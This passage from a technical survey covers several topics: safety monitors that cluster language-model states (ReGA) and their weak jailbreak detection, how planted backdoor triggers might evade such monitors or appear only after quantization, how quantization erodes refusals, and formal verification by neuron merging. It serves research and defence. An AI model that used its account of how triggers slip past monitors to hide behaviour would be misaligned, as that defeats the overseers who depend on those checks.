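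Adversarial texts may also be easier to catch this way than planted triggers. An adversarial attack changes a review just enough to change its label, which tends to leave the automaton's probabilities close to even. An attacker who plants a trigger can train the network to respond to it with full confidence, so the ratio might look normal.

### A safety score for language models

Language models have far larger internal states than these recurrent networks, and earlier attempts to build general-purpose Markov models of them needed hundreds to millions of states. *ReGA* uses 32 states because it keeps only the directions in which a set of safe and harmful examples differ most.

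ReGA starts with 640 examples, four-fifths of them safe. Half are prompts alone, and the other half also include a response. For each example, ReGA records the internal state at the model's middle layer. Principal component analysis then finds the eight directions along which these states vary most. This step doesn't use the labels, but the difference between safe and harmful requests should account for much of the variation, because the examples were chosen to include both. K-means then groups the states into 32 clusters by their positions along these directions.

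ReGA scores each cluster by the share of its examples that are safe. It scores each move between clusters by the move's probability in a Markov chain built only from safe examples, so moves that are rare in safe text score low. To judge a new input, ReGA adds the scores of the last few clusters (three by default) and the moves between them, and flags the input if the total is below a threshold.

In one worked example, ReGA uses five clusters and flags prompts that score below 5.34. One prompt asked for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities. The model's state spent three steps in a cluster with a safety score of 0.92, then moved to a cluster with a score of 0.12 and stayed there. That move had a probability of 0.01 in safe text. The clusters contributed 3.0 and the moves 1.8, so the prompt scored 4.8 and was flagged. A request for tips on staying healthy scored 6.5. The prompt "How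 to sing a song without drawing attention?" also involved some unusual moves, but it scored 6.0 because all its clusters were fairly safe.

On new prompts from the same sources as its examples, ReGA reached an average AUROC of 0.975 across six language models, most with about 7 billion parameters. Including responses raised this to 0.985. On prompts, the cluster scores alone reached 0.920 and the move scores alone 0.865, so the path adds information that the clusters lack. Focusing on safety helped even more. ReGA flagged 81% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, while a general-purpose Markov model flagged 21%.

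The results on less familiar inputs were much more uneven.

| Type of input | Average share flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|
| Ordinary requests and conversations from other datasets | 3% |
| Harmful requests and conversations from other datasets | 87% |
| Inappropriate topics | 76% |
| Hate speech | 72% |
| Help with crimes or other legal wrongs | 47% |
| Unqualified advice | 36% |
| Jailbreaks using role-playing | 48% |
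| Jailbreaks using technical terms | 40% |
| Jailbreaks using misspellings | 40% |
| Jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, a varied collection | 14% |

A jailbreak disguises a harmful request to get a model to comply when it would normally refuse. Models already refuse many undisguised harmful requests, so a monitor is most useful on jailbreaks, which is where ReGA misses the most. Its detection rate also varies more between models than the averages show. ReGA flagged 51% of jailbreaks on Llama 2 but only 7% on Koala, and these figures can't be inferred from an AUROC of 0.975.

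### What the chosen directions leave out

The internal states of a model with 7 billion parameters typically have 4,096 dimensions, and ReGA keeps a state's position along just eight directions. A trigger that moves the state only at right angles to those directions doesn't change that position, so the state stays in the same cluster. Adding more clusters wouldn't help, because the information is lost before clustering. Choosing directions based on known harms preserves the differences that matter for those harms, but may discard differences that matter for others.

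A trigger could also move the state along the chosen directions, but toward the states that benign prompts produce. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) planted triggers that make chat models answer harmful requests, then compared the models' internal states on benign prompts, harmful prompts and harmful prompts with the trigger. In the first layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful prompts produced similar states with or without the trigger. By layers 11 and 21, the states for harmful prompts with the trigger had moved toward those for benign prompts, and by layer 31 they were more similar to those for benign prompts than to those for harmful prompts without the trigger.

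ReGA would read this model's states at layer 16, in the middle of that drift. Li and colleagues didn't test ReGA, and the ReGA experiments didn't include models with planted triggers. Still, the drift suggests a trigger could raise a harmful request's safety score when the model is about to comply.

If the data used to form the clusters doesn't include the trigger, the trigger won't get its own cluster. A triggered state will instead receive the safety score of the nearest cluster of ordinary states, however far away that is. A developer could flag states that are unusually far from every cluster center, but this works only if the trigger produces such a state. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) showed that some planted behaviors appear only after a model is rounded to fewer bits, so even a perfect monitor of the original model would miss them.

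### Whether unknown triggers stand apart

Recent studies differ on whether triggers put language models into unusual internal states. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a planted trigger and found that, at the final layer, inputs containing the trigger formed clusters well away from ordinary inputs. The patterns in the middle layers were much harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues could make this comparison because they knew the trigger, and a defender who doesn't know it would have only ordinary inputs to plot.

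They also found a way around this problem by planting two more triggers of their own in the model and training it to bring the internal states for those two close together. The states for the original trigger moved close to them too. When they retrained the model to respond normally to their own triggers, the original one mostly stopped working as well. Across three models with triggers planted by fine-tuning, the average success rate of the original triggers fell from about 97% to 4.41%. A defender may therefore be able to disable a trigger without discovering what it is.

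Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tested more directly whether one known trigger helps detect others. They used sparse autoencoders to find the ten features that changed most when a planted jailbreak trigger was active, and trained a classifier on those features. They then applied the classifier to models with other planted behaviors, such as refusing harmless requests. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six language models.

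Different triggers evidently have something in common, but the shared signal is too weak to find a rare trigger. If one prompt in a million contains a trigger, even a detector that catches every trigger and wrongly flags only 1% of ordinary prompts will raise about 10,000 false alarms for each trigger it catches. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that their features carried over less well to triggers planted by editing a model's weights directly.

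*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect some triggers to resemble ordinary processing. Lasnier and colleagues studied models whose developers had planted harmless triggers during pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. A three-word Latin phrase makes these models switch from English to French or German. The researchers identified the ten attention heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most for ordinary text in the target language. Depending on the model and language, the two lists shared three to six heads, far more than expected by chance.

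The trigger works largely through the parts of the model that already handle French or German. If a researcher clustered this model's states, triggered prompts might well end up in the same cluster as ordinary French ones. Lasnier and colleagues warn that methods that look for abnormal activations can miss triggers like these. They leave open whether harmful behaviors also reuse existing parts of the model.

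The states still contain evidence of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which also studied language-switching triggers, used sparse autoencoder features to tell triggered prompts from similar untriggered ones almost perfectly. But the researchers knew the trigger and could pick the features that responded to it. Many of those features only indicated that the trigger was present, and switching them off rarely stopped the model from changing language. Someone who doesn't know the trigger can't use it to choose which of the many thousands of features to keep in a coarse model.

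The most encouraging evidence on unknown triggers comes from a method that doesn't discretize internal states. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a clean public model to reproduce a suspect model's internal states on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary behavior but not its hidden behavior. The two models' states should then differ most on prompts that trigger the hidden behavior.

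In all eight models with planted triggers, the difference was 7 to 205 standard deviations larger on triggered prompts than on ordinary ones. Prompts close to the trigger in meaning often stood out as well, which matters more to a defender who doesn't know what to look for. One model's trigger was an expression of obsession with Harry Potter, and prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter ranked first among 518 groups of test prompts. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained this model to hide the difference, the trigger worked less than half the time, but they tried this on only one trigger.

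The same idea could make a coarse model's omissions useful. A coarse model built from ordinary prompts also lacks the hidden behavior, so a developer could run it alongside the network and investigate any input on which their states differ sharply. But a coarse model also differs from the network on ordinary inputs. Haselhorst and colleagues used a full transformer as their reference so that the difference on ordinary prompts would be close to zero and the hidden behavior would stand out. With 32 clusters, rounding error on ordinary inputs could easily mask the difference caused by the hidden behavior.

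Haselhorst and colleagues' evidence is also weaker for triggers with no meaning. They deliberately placed a few groups of test prompts close to the triggers, but an arbitrary string of characters has no related prompts that a tester might include by chance. They don't expect their method to find such a trigger from ordinary text alone, and they caution that a clean result doesn't prove a model has no hidden behavior.

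## Does rounding a language model to fewer bits change its safety behavior?

Rounding a language model to fewer bits can change how often it refuses harmful requests, even when its average performance barely changes. The effect varies greatly between models and formats, and some rounded models refuse more often than the originals. Eight-bit formats usually do much less harm than 4-bit ones, with a few serious exceptions.

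Chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit rounded copies of the model that the developer evaluated, and a third party often makes these copies with a single command (Kaya, 2026, *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*).

### What the formats store

Eight bits can represent 256 values, and four bits only 16. Engineers spread these values over the range of the numbers they want to store. If a set of weights runs from −0.3 to 0.3, the 16 values lie 0.04 apart and the 256 values about 0.0024 apart. But if one weight in the set equals 3, the range becomes 3.3 and the 4-bit step grows to 0.22. All the other weights are then rounded to just three or four values.

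To limit this damage, most formats divide the weights into small groups and store a separate scale for each. A common 4-bit format uses groups of 64, with a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset per group. Those 32 extra bits, spread over 64 weights, raise storage to 4.5 bits per weight. Groups of 32 are more precise but use 5 bits per weight.

The simplest methods round each weight to the nearest available value. AWQ and GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods, use sample text to choose the rounded values. GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers, offers rounding levels from Q8_0, at about eight bits, down to Q2_K, at two to three. FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format whose values are closer together near zero.

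### Rounding weights and rounding states

A layer multiplies an internal state h by a matrix of weights W. If rounding changes the weights by E, the result changes from Wh to Wh + Eh. The states can still take as many values as before, but each one shifts a little. E is fixed in a given rounded copy of the model, so the same state always shifts in the same way.

If engineers round the state h instead of the weights, the layer computes W(h + e), where the error e depends on h. Two states that round to the same values then give exactly the same result, so the network has merged them. Most safety audits round only the weights, so they provide indirect evidence about discretized states. They show how much a small, systematic shift in the states can change a model's behavior, but not what happens when states merge.

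### Rounding the cache

Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) ran the most extensive direct test in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*. They took 11 chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and rounded only the KV cache, which holds a key vector and a value vector for each earlier token. They then measured how often each model complied with harmful requests that it had refused without the rounding.

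| Model | Refusals lost |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.3% at 4 bits |
| Mistral-7B | 15.2% at 4 bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% at 4 bits, 58.1% at 2 bits |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.8% at 3 bits, 91.8% at 2 bits |

No single number of bits is both efficient and safe for all these models. Larger models tended to keep refusing at lower bit counts, but Qwen-2.5-72B still lost 98.4% of its refusals at 2 bits.

Developers usually check a rounded model's perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text. Mistral-7B lost one in seven of its refusals at 4 bits, but its perplexity rose by only 3%, so this check would probably have missed the loss. By contrast, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity climbed to 31 at 3 bits, but the model lost only 1.7% of its refusals.

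Qwen's failure was much easier for an operator to notice, because its perplexity had already grown 1,803-fold at 6 bits. *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026) found a similar general breakdown in this family of models. With an FP8 cache and no special protection for the first layer, a Qwen2.5 model solved 1.6% of the problems on a math test, while models from two other families solved 67% and 76%.

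Eight bits are not always enough to preserve safety behavior either. In vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with one FP8 cache format and 7.1% with a more precise one. It lost only 0.2% with evenly spaced 8-bit values. FP8 uses some of its bits to cover a wide range, which leaves fewer for precision.

Xu and colleagues trace much of the damage to channels sharing a scale. A channel is one dimension of a key or value vector, and a few outlier channels take much larger values than the rest. Suppose an outlier channel has a range of 100, and a channel that matters for refusal has a range of 4. If they share one 4-bit scale, the step between rounded values is 100/15, or about 6.7. That is wider than the second channel's whole range, so rounding erases almost all of its variation. With its own scale, the second channel would have a step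 of about 0.27.

The average squared rounding error grows with the square of the step size. A separate scale therefore removes 1 − (4/100)², or 99.84%, of the channel's squared error. But if refusal depends on the outlier channels, a separate scale hardly helps, because those channels already determine the step size.

Different remedies worked for Gemma and Qwen. Giving each group of 64 channels its own scale reduced Gemma's losses at 2 bits from 91.8% to 2.7%, but it barely helped Qwen at 4 bits. Keeping Qwen's first two layers at 16 bits reduced its losses from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory. Xu and colleagues could choose a suitable remedy for each model from tests on a few dozen harmful requests, but only because they knew which behavior they wanted to preserve.

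Severe rounding can also destroy a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had previously refused, while its refusal rate on safe requests rose from 2.0% to 85.2%. Counting refusals of safe and unsafe requests together could have made the model look more cautious.

Declining to answer when appropriate is also a safety behavior. *Faithfulness Is Not Free* (2026) rounded the cache of models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Results with an 8-bit cache stayed close to the original. In one setting with a single retrieved passage, a 4-bit cache reduced the share of questions the model declined to answer from 51.3% to 31.7%. This raised some of its scores, because guessing more often sometimes produces correct answers.

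### Rounding activations

*Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) kept all weights at 16 bits and rounded only activations. The original Llama-3.1-8B complied with one of 520 harmful instructions. Depending on the rounding method, it complied with 33% or 42% of them with 8-bit activations, and 47% or 55% with 4-bit activations.

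These losses were easier to detect than Mistral's. Perplexity rose by 19% to 34%, from 8.05 to between 9.56 and 10.79, which a careful developer might have noticed. The safety loss from a different approximation was harder to detect. This method replaces the activations closest to zero with zero, so many slightly different states become the same. When it did this to a quarter of the activations, harmful compliance rose to 28.9%, while perplexity rose only from 8.05 to 8.09.

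At 90%, harmful compliance fell almost to zero, but perplexity exceeded 200. The model had stopped producing meaningful text, so it couldn't give useful answers to harmful requests. A low rate of harmful compliance is a good sign only if the model still works.

The damage came mainly from the first four to seven layers, depending on the model. In Llama-2-7B's first layer, harmful and harmless requests formed clearly separate groups before approximation and overlapped considerably afterward. We would expect this if a coarse partition put harmful requests in the same regions as harmless ones, but the overlap alone doesn't prove that it caused the model to comply with harmful requests.

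Other evidence on activation rounding is more reassuring. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, compared AWQ and GPTQ with formats that also round activations while the model runs. Safety declined in both groups but was more stable in the formats that round activations. The comparison can't isolate the effect of rounding activations, because those formats generally use eight bits, while AWQ and GPTQ builds usually use four.

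It does suggest that 8-bit activations need not be as harmful as Zhang and colleagues found. Their rounding formula sets the scale from the largest activation, so outliers may have made the steps unusually coarse. The rise in perplexity fits this explanation. Al Hakim and colleagues also found larger safety losses in Korean and Arabic than in English, so an English-only test could miss much of the damage.

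### Quality scores and refusals

Developers often check a rounded model's quality first and test its safety only if the quality looks suspicious. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this shortcut on 45 rounded builds and six baselines, made from six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. The study rounded only weights.

In nine builds, quality stayed within two points of the baseline or improved, while refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds. The largest drop in refusals was 68.18 points, in a GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B. This build would have passed under the shortcut because its BERTScore, which measures how closely a model's text resembles a reference text, rose by 8.49 points.

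Kadadekar examined 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure. In every pairing, the relationship was positive for some models and negative for others, so no simple correction would make quality a reliable guide to safety. A developer who learned from one model that falling quality means falling safety could draw the wrong conclusion about another.

The exact losses are less certain than their decimal places imply, because they depend on how refusals are counted. When an AI judge labeled the answers, the largest change in any GPTQ build was 51 points instead of 68. One of the nine builds, in the Q3_K_S format, lost 13.6 points on the main measure, but by the judge's labels no build in that format changed by more than 8.2 points, which would put it below the study's threshold of 10. Kadadekar nevertheless reports that all the dangerous builds stayed in that category when a second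 AI judge relabeled the answers.

In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show how large such a measurement error can get. They deleted about 70% of the cache instead of rounding it, then counted refusals in two ways. For Llama-3.2-3B, a search for standard refusal phrases made refusals appear to fall from 96% to 39%. A trained classifier put them at 100% before and after the deletion, because the model was still refusing in different words. In a similar test on Qwen2.5-3B, people who read the disputed answers agreed with the classifier in 53 of 56 cases.

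Kadadekar also examined the models' internal states. Earlier research had found that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the space of these states. In every AWQ and GPTQ build, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original, where 1 means the same direction. This included the build that lost 68 points, so the measure did not detect the loss.

A cosine compares two directions but ignores how far along them a request moves the model's state. If rounding moves harmful requests a short distance back across the boundary between refusing and complying, the direction can stay the same while the model's answers change. A model may also recognize danger internally and still comply. *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) measures recognition separately by checking whether a model's internal states bring up words about danger more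 strongly for harmful requests than for harmless ones that sound alarming. This measure can show whether rounding damaged recognition or only what follows from it, but it can't replace testing the model's answers.

Changes in the wording of refusals were a better warning sign. Dangerous builds tended to replace their standard opening phrases with more varied ones. A score based on these changes flagged all nine dangerous builds and one borderline case, and rated 23 others low risk. But Kadadekar chose the score's features and threshold using the same builds, so the score may do worse on new ones.

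### Telling a real shift from chance

Before attributing a changed answer to rounding, we need to know how often answers change by chance. Kaya pre-registered the main tests for a study of three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The study gave each original model and its rounded versions the same prompts, and used an 8-bit build as a control.

The controls changed many individual answers without measurably changing the overall rate of harmful ones. In a stress setting designed to make refusal harder, going from 16 bits to 8 changed the judge's label on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts in the three models. The rate of harmful answers changed by +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 percentage points, all consistent with zero.

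Kaya calls the share of changed labels "churn". When a language model writes its next token, two options are sometimes almost equally likely. A tiny disturbance can change which one it picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. If the original answer was close to the boundary between refusing and complying, its label can flip in either direction. The 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B changed 104 of 562 labels in the stress setting, 52 toward harm and 52 away from it. Fidelity on these labels was therefore 81.5%, although the rate of harmful answers didn't change.

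Safety behavior did shift in two 4-bit builds. In the stress setting, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful answers rose from 18.0% to 24.2% according to the AI judge, an increase of 6.2 points. Based on human labels, the increase was 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error (6.0 to 33.4). A length limit cut off many answers just as the model began to comply, and the judge often didn't count these as harmful. Kaya was the only human labeler and didn't know which build had produced each answer.

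Llama-3.2-3B shifted the other way. On 400 jailbreak prompts outside the stress setting, its compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, a drop of 10.3 points when calculated from unrounded figures. The 4-bit build's refusal rate also rose by 5.7 points on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had probably become more likely to refuse that style without getting better at recognizing harm. The third model, Qwen3-4B, didn't shift significantly in either setting.

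### Why the direction varies

Kaya tested whether any change to the weights of the same size as rounding would have the same effect. Three control models had the real rounding errors applied in shuffled order, and three had random errors of equal size. Averaged over all six, the shifts were close to zero, at +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B.

Kaya also reversed the real error, by subtracting it from the weights instead of adding it, and tried it at half and double strength.

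| Rounding error | Qwen2.5-3B: likelihood loss | Qwen2.5-3B: shift in harmful answers | Llama-3.2-3B: likelihood loss | Llama-3.2-3B: shift in compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 0.131 | −3.0 points | 0.061 | +3.7 points |
| Half | 0.033 | +2.7 points | 0.005 | −5.8 points |
| Full (the 4-bit build) | 0.144 | +6.2 points | 0.038 | −10.3 points |
| Double | 0.855 | +10.7 points | 0.224 | −17.8 points |

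Reversing the error reversed both shifts. Neither reversed shift is distinguishable from zero on its own, but both differ clearly from those in the corresponding 4-bit builds. The shifts also grew roughly in proportion to the error.

A simple approximation explains this pattern. Let g be the vector of how much the compliance rate changes per small increase in each weight. A small error E in the weights then changes the rate by roughly g·E, the sum of each weight's error times its effect. Reversing E reverses the sign of this sum, and doubling E doubles it. Shuffled errors are as likely to give a positive sum as a negative one, so their average effect is near zero. Whether compliance rises or falls therefore depends on how the errors in a particular build combine with that model's sensitivities, and a different rounding method can reverse the direction.

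The evidence for Llama-3.2-3B is less clear than the averages suggest. Its three shuffled versions shifted by −7.3, −1.0 and −6.0 points, while the three random ones shifted by +6.5, +0.3 and +0.8. The shuffled versions alone average almost half the real shift. Part of the effect may therefore come from the sizes of the errors within each group rather than their exact arrangement, but six controls are too few to tell.

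The same table shows why average likelihood is a poor guide. Kaya's likelihood loss measures how much worse a build predicts the original model's own answers to harmless prompts. The original model is close to the best possible predictor of its own answers, so a small error in any direction makes the prediction worse. The loss therefore depends mostly on the size of the error and grows roughly with its square. For Qwen2.5-3B, reversing the error left the loss almost unchanged, and halving the error reduced the loss to about a quarter.

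As the rounding error gets smaller, its effect on compliance shrinks more slowly than its effect on likelihood. With the error at half strength, Llama-3.2-3B's likelihood loss was only 0.005, which a developer would probably not notice, but its compliance fell by 5.8 points. Harmless prompts also rarely call for refusal, so an average over them gives refusal almost no weight.

Kaya recorded how far each prompt moved the model along its internal refusal direction, which Kadadekar's cosine doesn't measure, but this didn't reliably predict changes in behavior either. The 4-bit builds moved as expected, with Qwen2.5-3B shifting toward compliance and Llama-3.2-3B toward refusal. But several other builds moved Qwen2.5-3B nearly as far without changing its behavior.

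### Where the audits disagree

Kadadekar and Kaya both tested Llama-3.2-3B, with different results. In Kadadekar's audit, refusal rates fell by 22.7 points with AWQ and 20.9 points with GPTQ. In Kaya's study, AWQ had no clear effect on compliance with jailbreaks, and GPTQ reduced it by 5.2 points. The studies used different prompts and scoring methods. Their builds also came from different software, so two builds with the same name can contain different rounding errors.

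Kadadekar and Kaya agree better about Q4_K_M, a popular GGUF format. It changed refusal by at most 2.7 points in Kadadekar's six models, according to the AI judge, and caused no significant shift in the two models Kaya tried. The number of bits doesn't explain this, because the version of Kaya's default format with groups of 32 also uses 5 bits per weight, and it did shift Qwen2.5-3B. Kaya also cites an audit of 66 rounded builds by Kharinaev and colleagues, in which no method was consistently safest.

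Some rounding methods also train the model further, which can itself change the model's behavior. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three such methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which originally complied with 0.3% of harmful instructions. After training on harmless examples, the 4-bit versions complied with 17% to 42%, and the 8-bit versions with 15% to 42%. The additional training probably caused most of the increase, because if rounding were the main cause, using 8 bits instead of 4 should have reduced compliance much more. When the training data contained just ten harmful examples, compliance at 4 bits rose to between 71% and 85%.

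AWQ involves no such training. In the same study, its 4-bit version of the model complied with 42.4% of the instructions, 12.6 points more than the original's 29.8%. Both rates were measured under settings that make a model's answers more random, so comparing 42.4% with the original's rate under less random settings could overstate the effect. Chen and colleagues restored most of the lost safety by retraining a small, carefully chosen part of the weights, which developers can do for known harms.

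How often the original model complies with harmful requests also affects whether a change appears to raise or lower compliance. If the model refuses practically everything, as Llama-3.1-8B did in Zhang and colleagues' tests, random changes can only make it comply more. Kaya's original models gave harmful answers or complied on 18% and 45% of prompts in the two key tests, so compliance could rise or fall. This may be why Zhang and colleagues found that random noise in the activations raised harmful compliance in all ten of their models, whereas Kaya's random weight errors had little average effect. Zhang and colleagues also searched for the amount of noise that did the most harm, while Kaya matched the size of a real rounding error.

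Nearly all the audits used open models with at most a few tens of billions of parameters, and the two weight-only audits with the closest controls tested none larger than about 7 billion. It isn't clear how far the results apply to the much larger models that leading companies run. Most of the prompts were single requests in English, while real misuse can involve long conversations. When Xu and colleagues tried conversations that gradually pressed for compliance, Qwen lost 75% of its refusals with a 4-bit cache and Mistral lost none, although Mistral had lost 15.2% on single requests.

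The audits also deliberately tested behavior that is easy to elicit. Their prompts were mostly requests that a safe model should refuse, along with harmless ones that resemble them. A failure on one ordinary input in 10,000 would rarely appear in sets of a few hundred prompts. The audits could miss behavior that someone planted to appear only after rounding, if none of the prompts trigger it.

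## What can formal verification prove from a coarse model?

Formal verification can prove that a network obeys a rule on every input in a stated set, including rare inputs and triggers that nobody has found. The proof can use a coarse model, as long as that model includes everything the network can do on the set. Formal verification works best on fairly small networks and on rules about a few numbers. A rule like "never write harmful text" is hard even to state formally.

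### Over-approximation

Suppose a network computes a risk score N(x) that must not exceed a limit c for any input x in a given set. An over-approximation is a coarse model whose score, N̄(x), is at least N(x) for every x in the set. If a proof tool shows that N̄(x) ≤ c throughout the set, then N(x) ≤ N̄(x) ≤ c, so the network also stays within the limit.

If the network breaks the limit on some input, the coarse model therefore breaks it there too. By construction, it flags every unsafe input in the set (100% recall), however rare, without anyone having to guess the trigger or sample it by chance.

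Over-approximation can cause false alarms. A coarse model that gives every input an enormous score is an over-approximation with perfect recall, but it can't prove anything because every score is over the limit. A useful model has to be simple enough to check and close enough to the network that its score stays under the limit.

The proof also covers nothing outside the set. For image classifiers, researchers often use the set of all images in which no pixel differs from a given photo by more than a small amount. A sticky note on a stop sign changes some pixels a lot, so a photo of the sign with the note usually falls outside the set around the clean photo, and the proof doesn't apply to it.

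### Merging neurons safely

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) builds over-approximations of a network by merging neurons. The merged network is coarse because it has fewer neurons, but it still computes with real numbers. The method applies to networks whose hidden neurons output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's values.

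Merging two arbitrary neurons could lower the network's output, which would break the guarantee. The method therefore first splits each hidden neuron into up to four copies and divides its outgoing connections among them. Each copy's outgoing weights all have the same sign, and raising the copy's value can push the final output in only one direction. Splitting leaves the output unchanged but can make the network four times larger. The method then merges copies within a layer that match in both sign and direction.

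When raising two neurons' values raises the output, the merged neuron gets the larger of their incoming weights on each connection and the sum of their outgoing weights. In one of Elboher and colleagues' examples, neuron A computes max(0, 4x₁ − x₂) with an outgoing weight of 8, and neuron B computes max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂) with an outgoing weight of 4. The merged neuron computes max(0, 4x₁ − x₂) with an outgoing weight of 12. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, merging raises the output from 8 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 40 to 12 × 4 = 48. Since x₁ and x₂ are never negative here, the merged neuron's value is at least as large as A's and B's, so merging never lowers the output. When raising the neurons' values lowers the output, the merged neuron gets the smaller incoming weights instead.

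### Splitting after a false alarm

Suppose the original network outputs 3 on some input and the merged network outputs 5. If the limit is 10, the gap may not matter, because the merged network might stay below 10 on every input in the set. But if the limit is 4, the proof tool will report a violation. Running the original network on the same input gives 3, so the counterexample is spurious. Splitting a merged neuron might lower the merged network's output to 3.5, which is under the limit.

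Computer scientists call the resulting loop counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. A proof tool checks the merged network. If it proves there is no violation, the original network is safe on the whole set. If it finds a violation, running the original network once on the same input shows whether the violation is real. If it is real, the search ends. Otherwise, the loop makes a split and the tool checks again. No split can raise the merged network's output or lower it below the original's. In the worst case, the loop undoes every merge and the tool has to check the original network, so the loop always ends if each check does.

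Elboher and colleagues also use the false alarm to choose which neuron to split off. For each original neuron, they measure how much its incoming weights differ from those of the merged neuron that replaced it, and how much the two neurons' values differ on the counterexample. They multiply the two differences and split off the original neuron with the largest product. The property-directed search on recurrent networks uses a similar loop but can't prove safety, because L*'s automaton can omit some of the network's behavior.

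Elboher and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its 45 small networks read data such as another aircraft's position and speed and recommend whether to turn. One kind of rule requires the networks to advise "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is far away. Because the networks have so few inputs, a set of input values can cover every such situation, including ones that would almost never occur in a simulation. Elboher and colleagues combined their method with an existing proof tool, Marabou, and allowed 20 hours per question.

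| | Two ACAS Xu rules | Robustness to small input changes |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 90 | 900 |
| Settled by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Settled with merging | 58 | 805 |
| Median time, Marabou alone | 63,671 s | 15.07 s |
| Median time with merging | 1,045 s | 0.026 s |
| Average size of the merged network | 385 neurons | 104 neurons |

The times cover only questions that both versions settled. Merging made the typical proof far faster, but it left 88 more of the robustness questions unsettled. On the two ACAS Xu rules, copying added more neurons than merging removed, so the merged networks were larger on average than the 310-neuron originals, but they were still easier to check. Starting from the coarsest possible network was almost always faster than starting with a more cautious merge, which Elboher and colleagues had expected to save time by causing fewer false alarms.

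*Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (Chau, Křetínský and Mohr, 2023) points out that the merged network depends on the rule being checked, because the kind of each neuron depends on which output the rule concerns. A developer who wants to check another rule has to start again.

### Merging by weights or by behavior

A coarse model that developers can reuse for many rules has to resemble the network more generally. Chau and colleagues distinguish two ways to decide which neurons are similar enough to merge. Syntactic methods compare the neurons' weights, and semantic methods compare the neurons' values on a sample of inputs.

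δ-bisimulation, a method due to Prabhakar, is syntactic. Two neurons in the same layer are δ-bisimilar if they use the same activation function, their biases differ by at most δ, and so do their incoming weights on every connection. When δ is 0, the neurons compute the same value on every input, so one of them can do the work of both and nothing is lost. When δ is larger, a mathematical bound limits how far the merged network's output can be from the original's. The bound applies to any input, but it grows with the size of the input and the number of layers.

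Suppose neurons A and B have the same weights, except that B also reads one corner pixel, with a weight of 3. If that pixel is black (0) in every sample image, A and B have the same value on all of them, and a semantic method will treat them as duplicates. If it keeps A and drops B, the merged network ignores the corner pixel, even though a white pixel there could set off a trigger through B. A syntactic method with δ below 3 would not merge them.

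On ordinary inputs, semantic merging works better. Chau and colleagues' method, LiNNA, replaces a neuron with a weighted combination of others in its layer, chosen to match the neuron's values on the sample. In networks with 400 or more neurons trained on handwritten digits, LiNNA could remove 80% of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy, while δ-bisimulation could remove up to 55%. Part of this gap comes from LiNNA's use of combinations, since δ-bisimulation replaces a group of neurons with one of its members. But DeepAbstract, a semantic method that also keeps a single member, was still generally more accurate than δ-bisimulation.

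Chau and colleagues also prove a bound for LiNNA. In a network with L layers, the output error is at most

b(a^{L−1} − 1)/(a − 1).

Here a measures how much a layer can amplify an existing error, and b is proportional to ε, the largest mismatch between a removed neuron and its replacement. This is the error recursion from the section on merging states, with layers in place of time steps. So when a is above 1, the bound soon becomes too loose to prove anything about a deep network.

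The bound also requires the mismatch to stay below ε on every input it covers, but LiNNA measures the mismatch only on its sample. On new test images, the mismatch was usually much smaller than its maximum on the sample, but for some neurons and images it was larger. An image with an unknown trigger could easily be such an exception. LiNNA's bound is therefore proven only for the sampled inputs and is, at best, evidence about similar ones.

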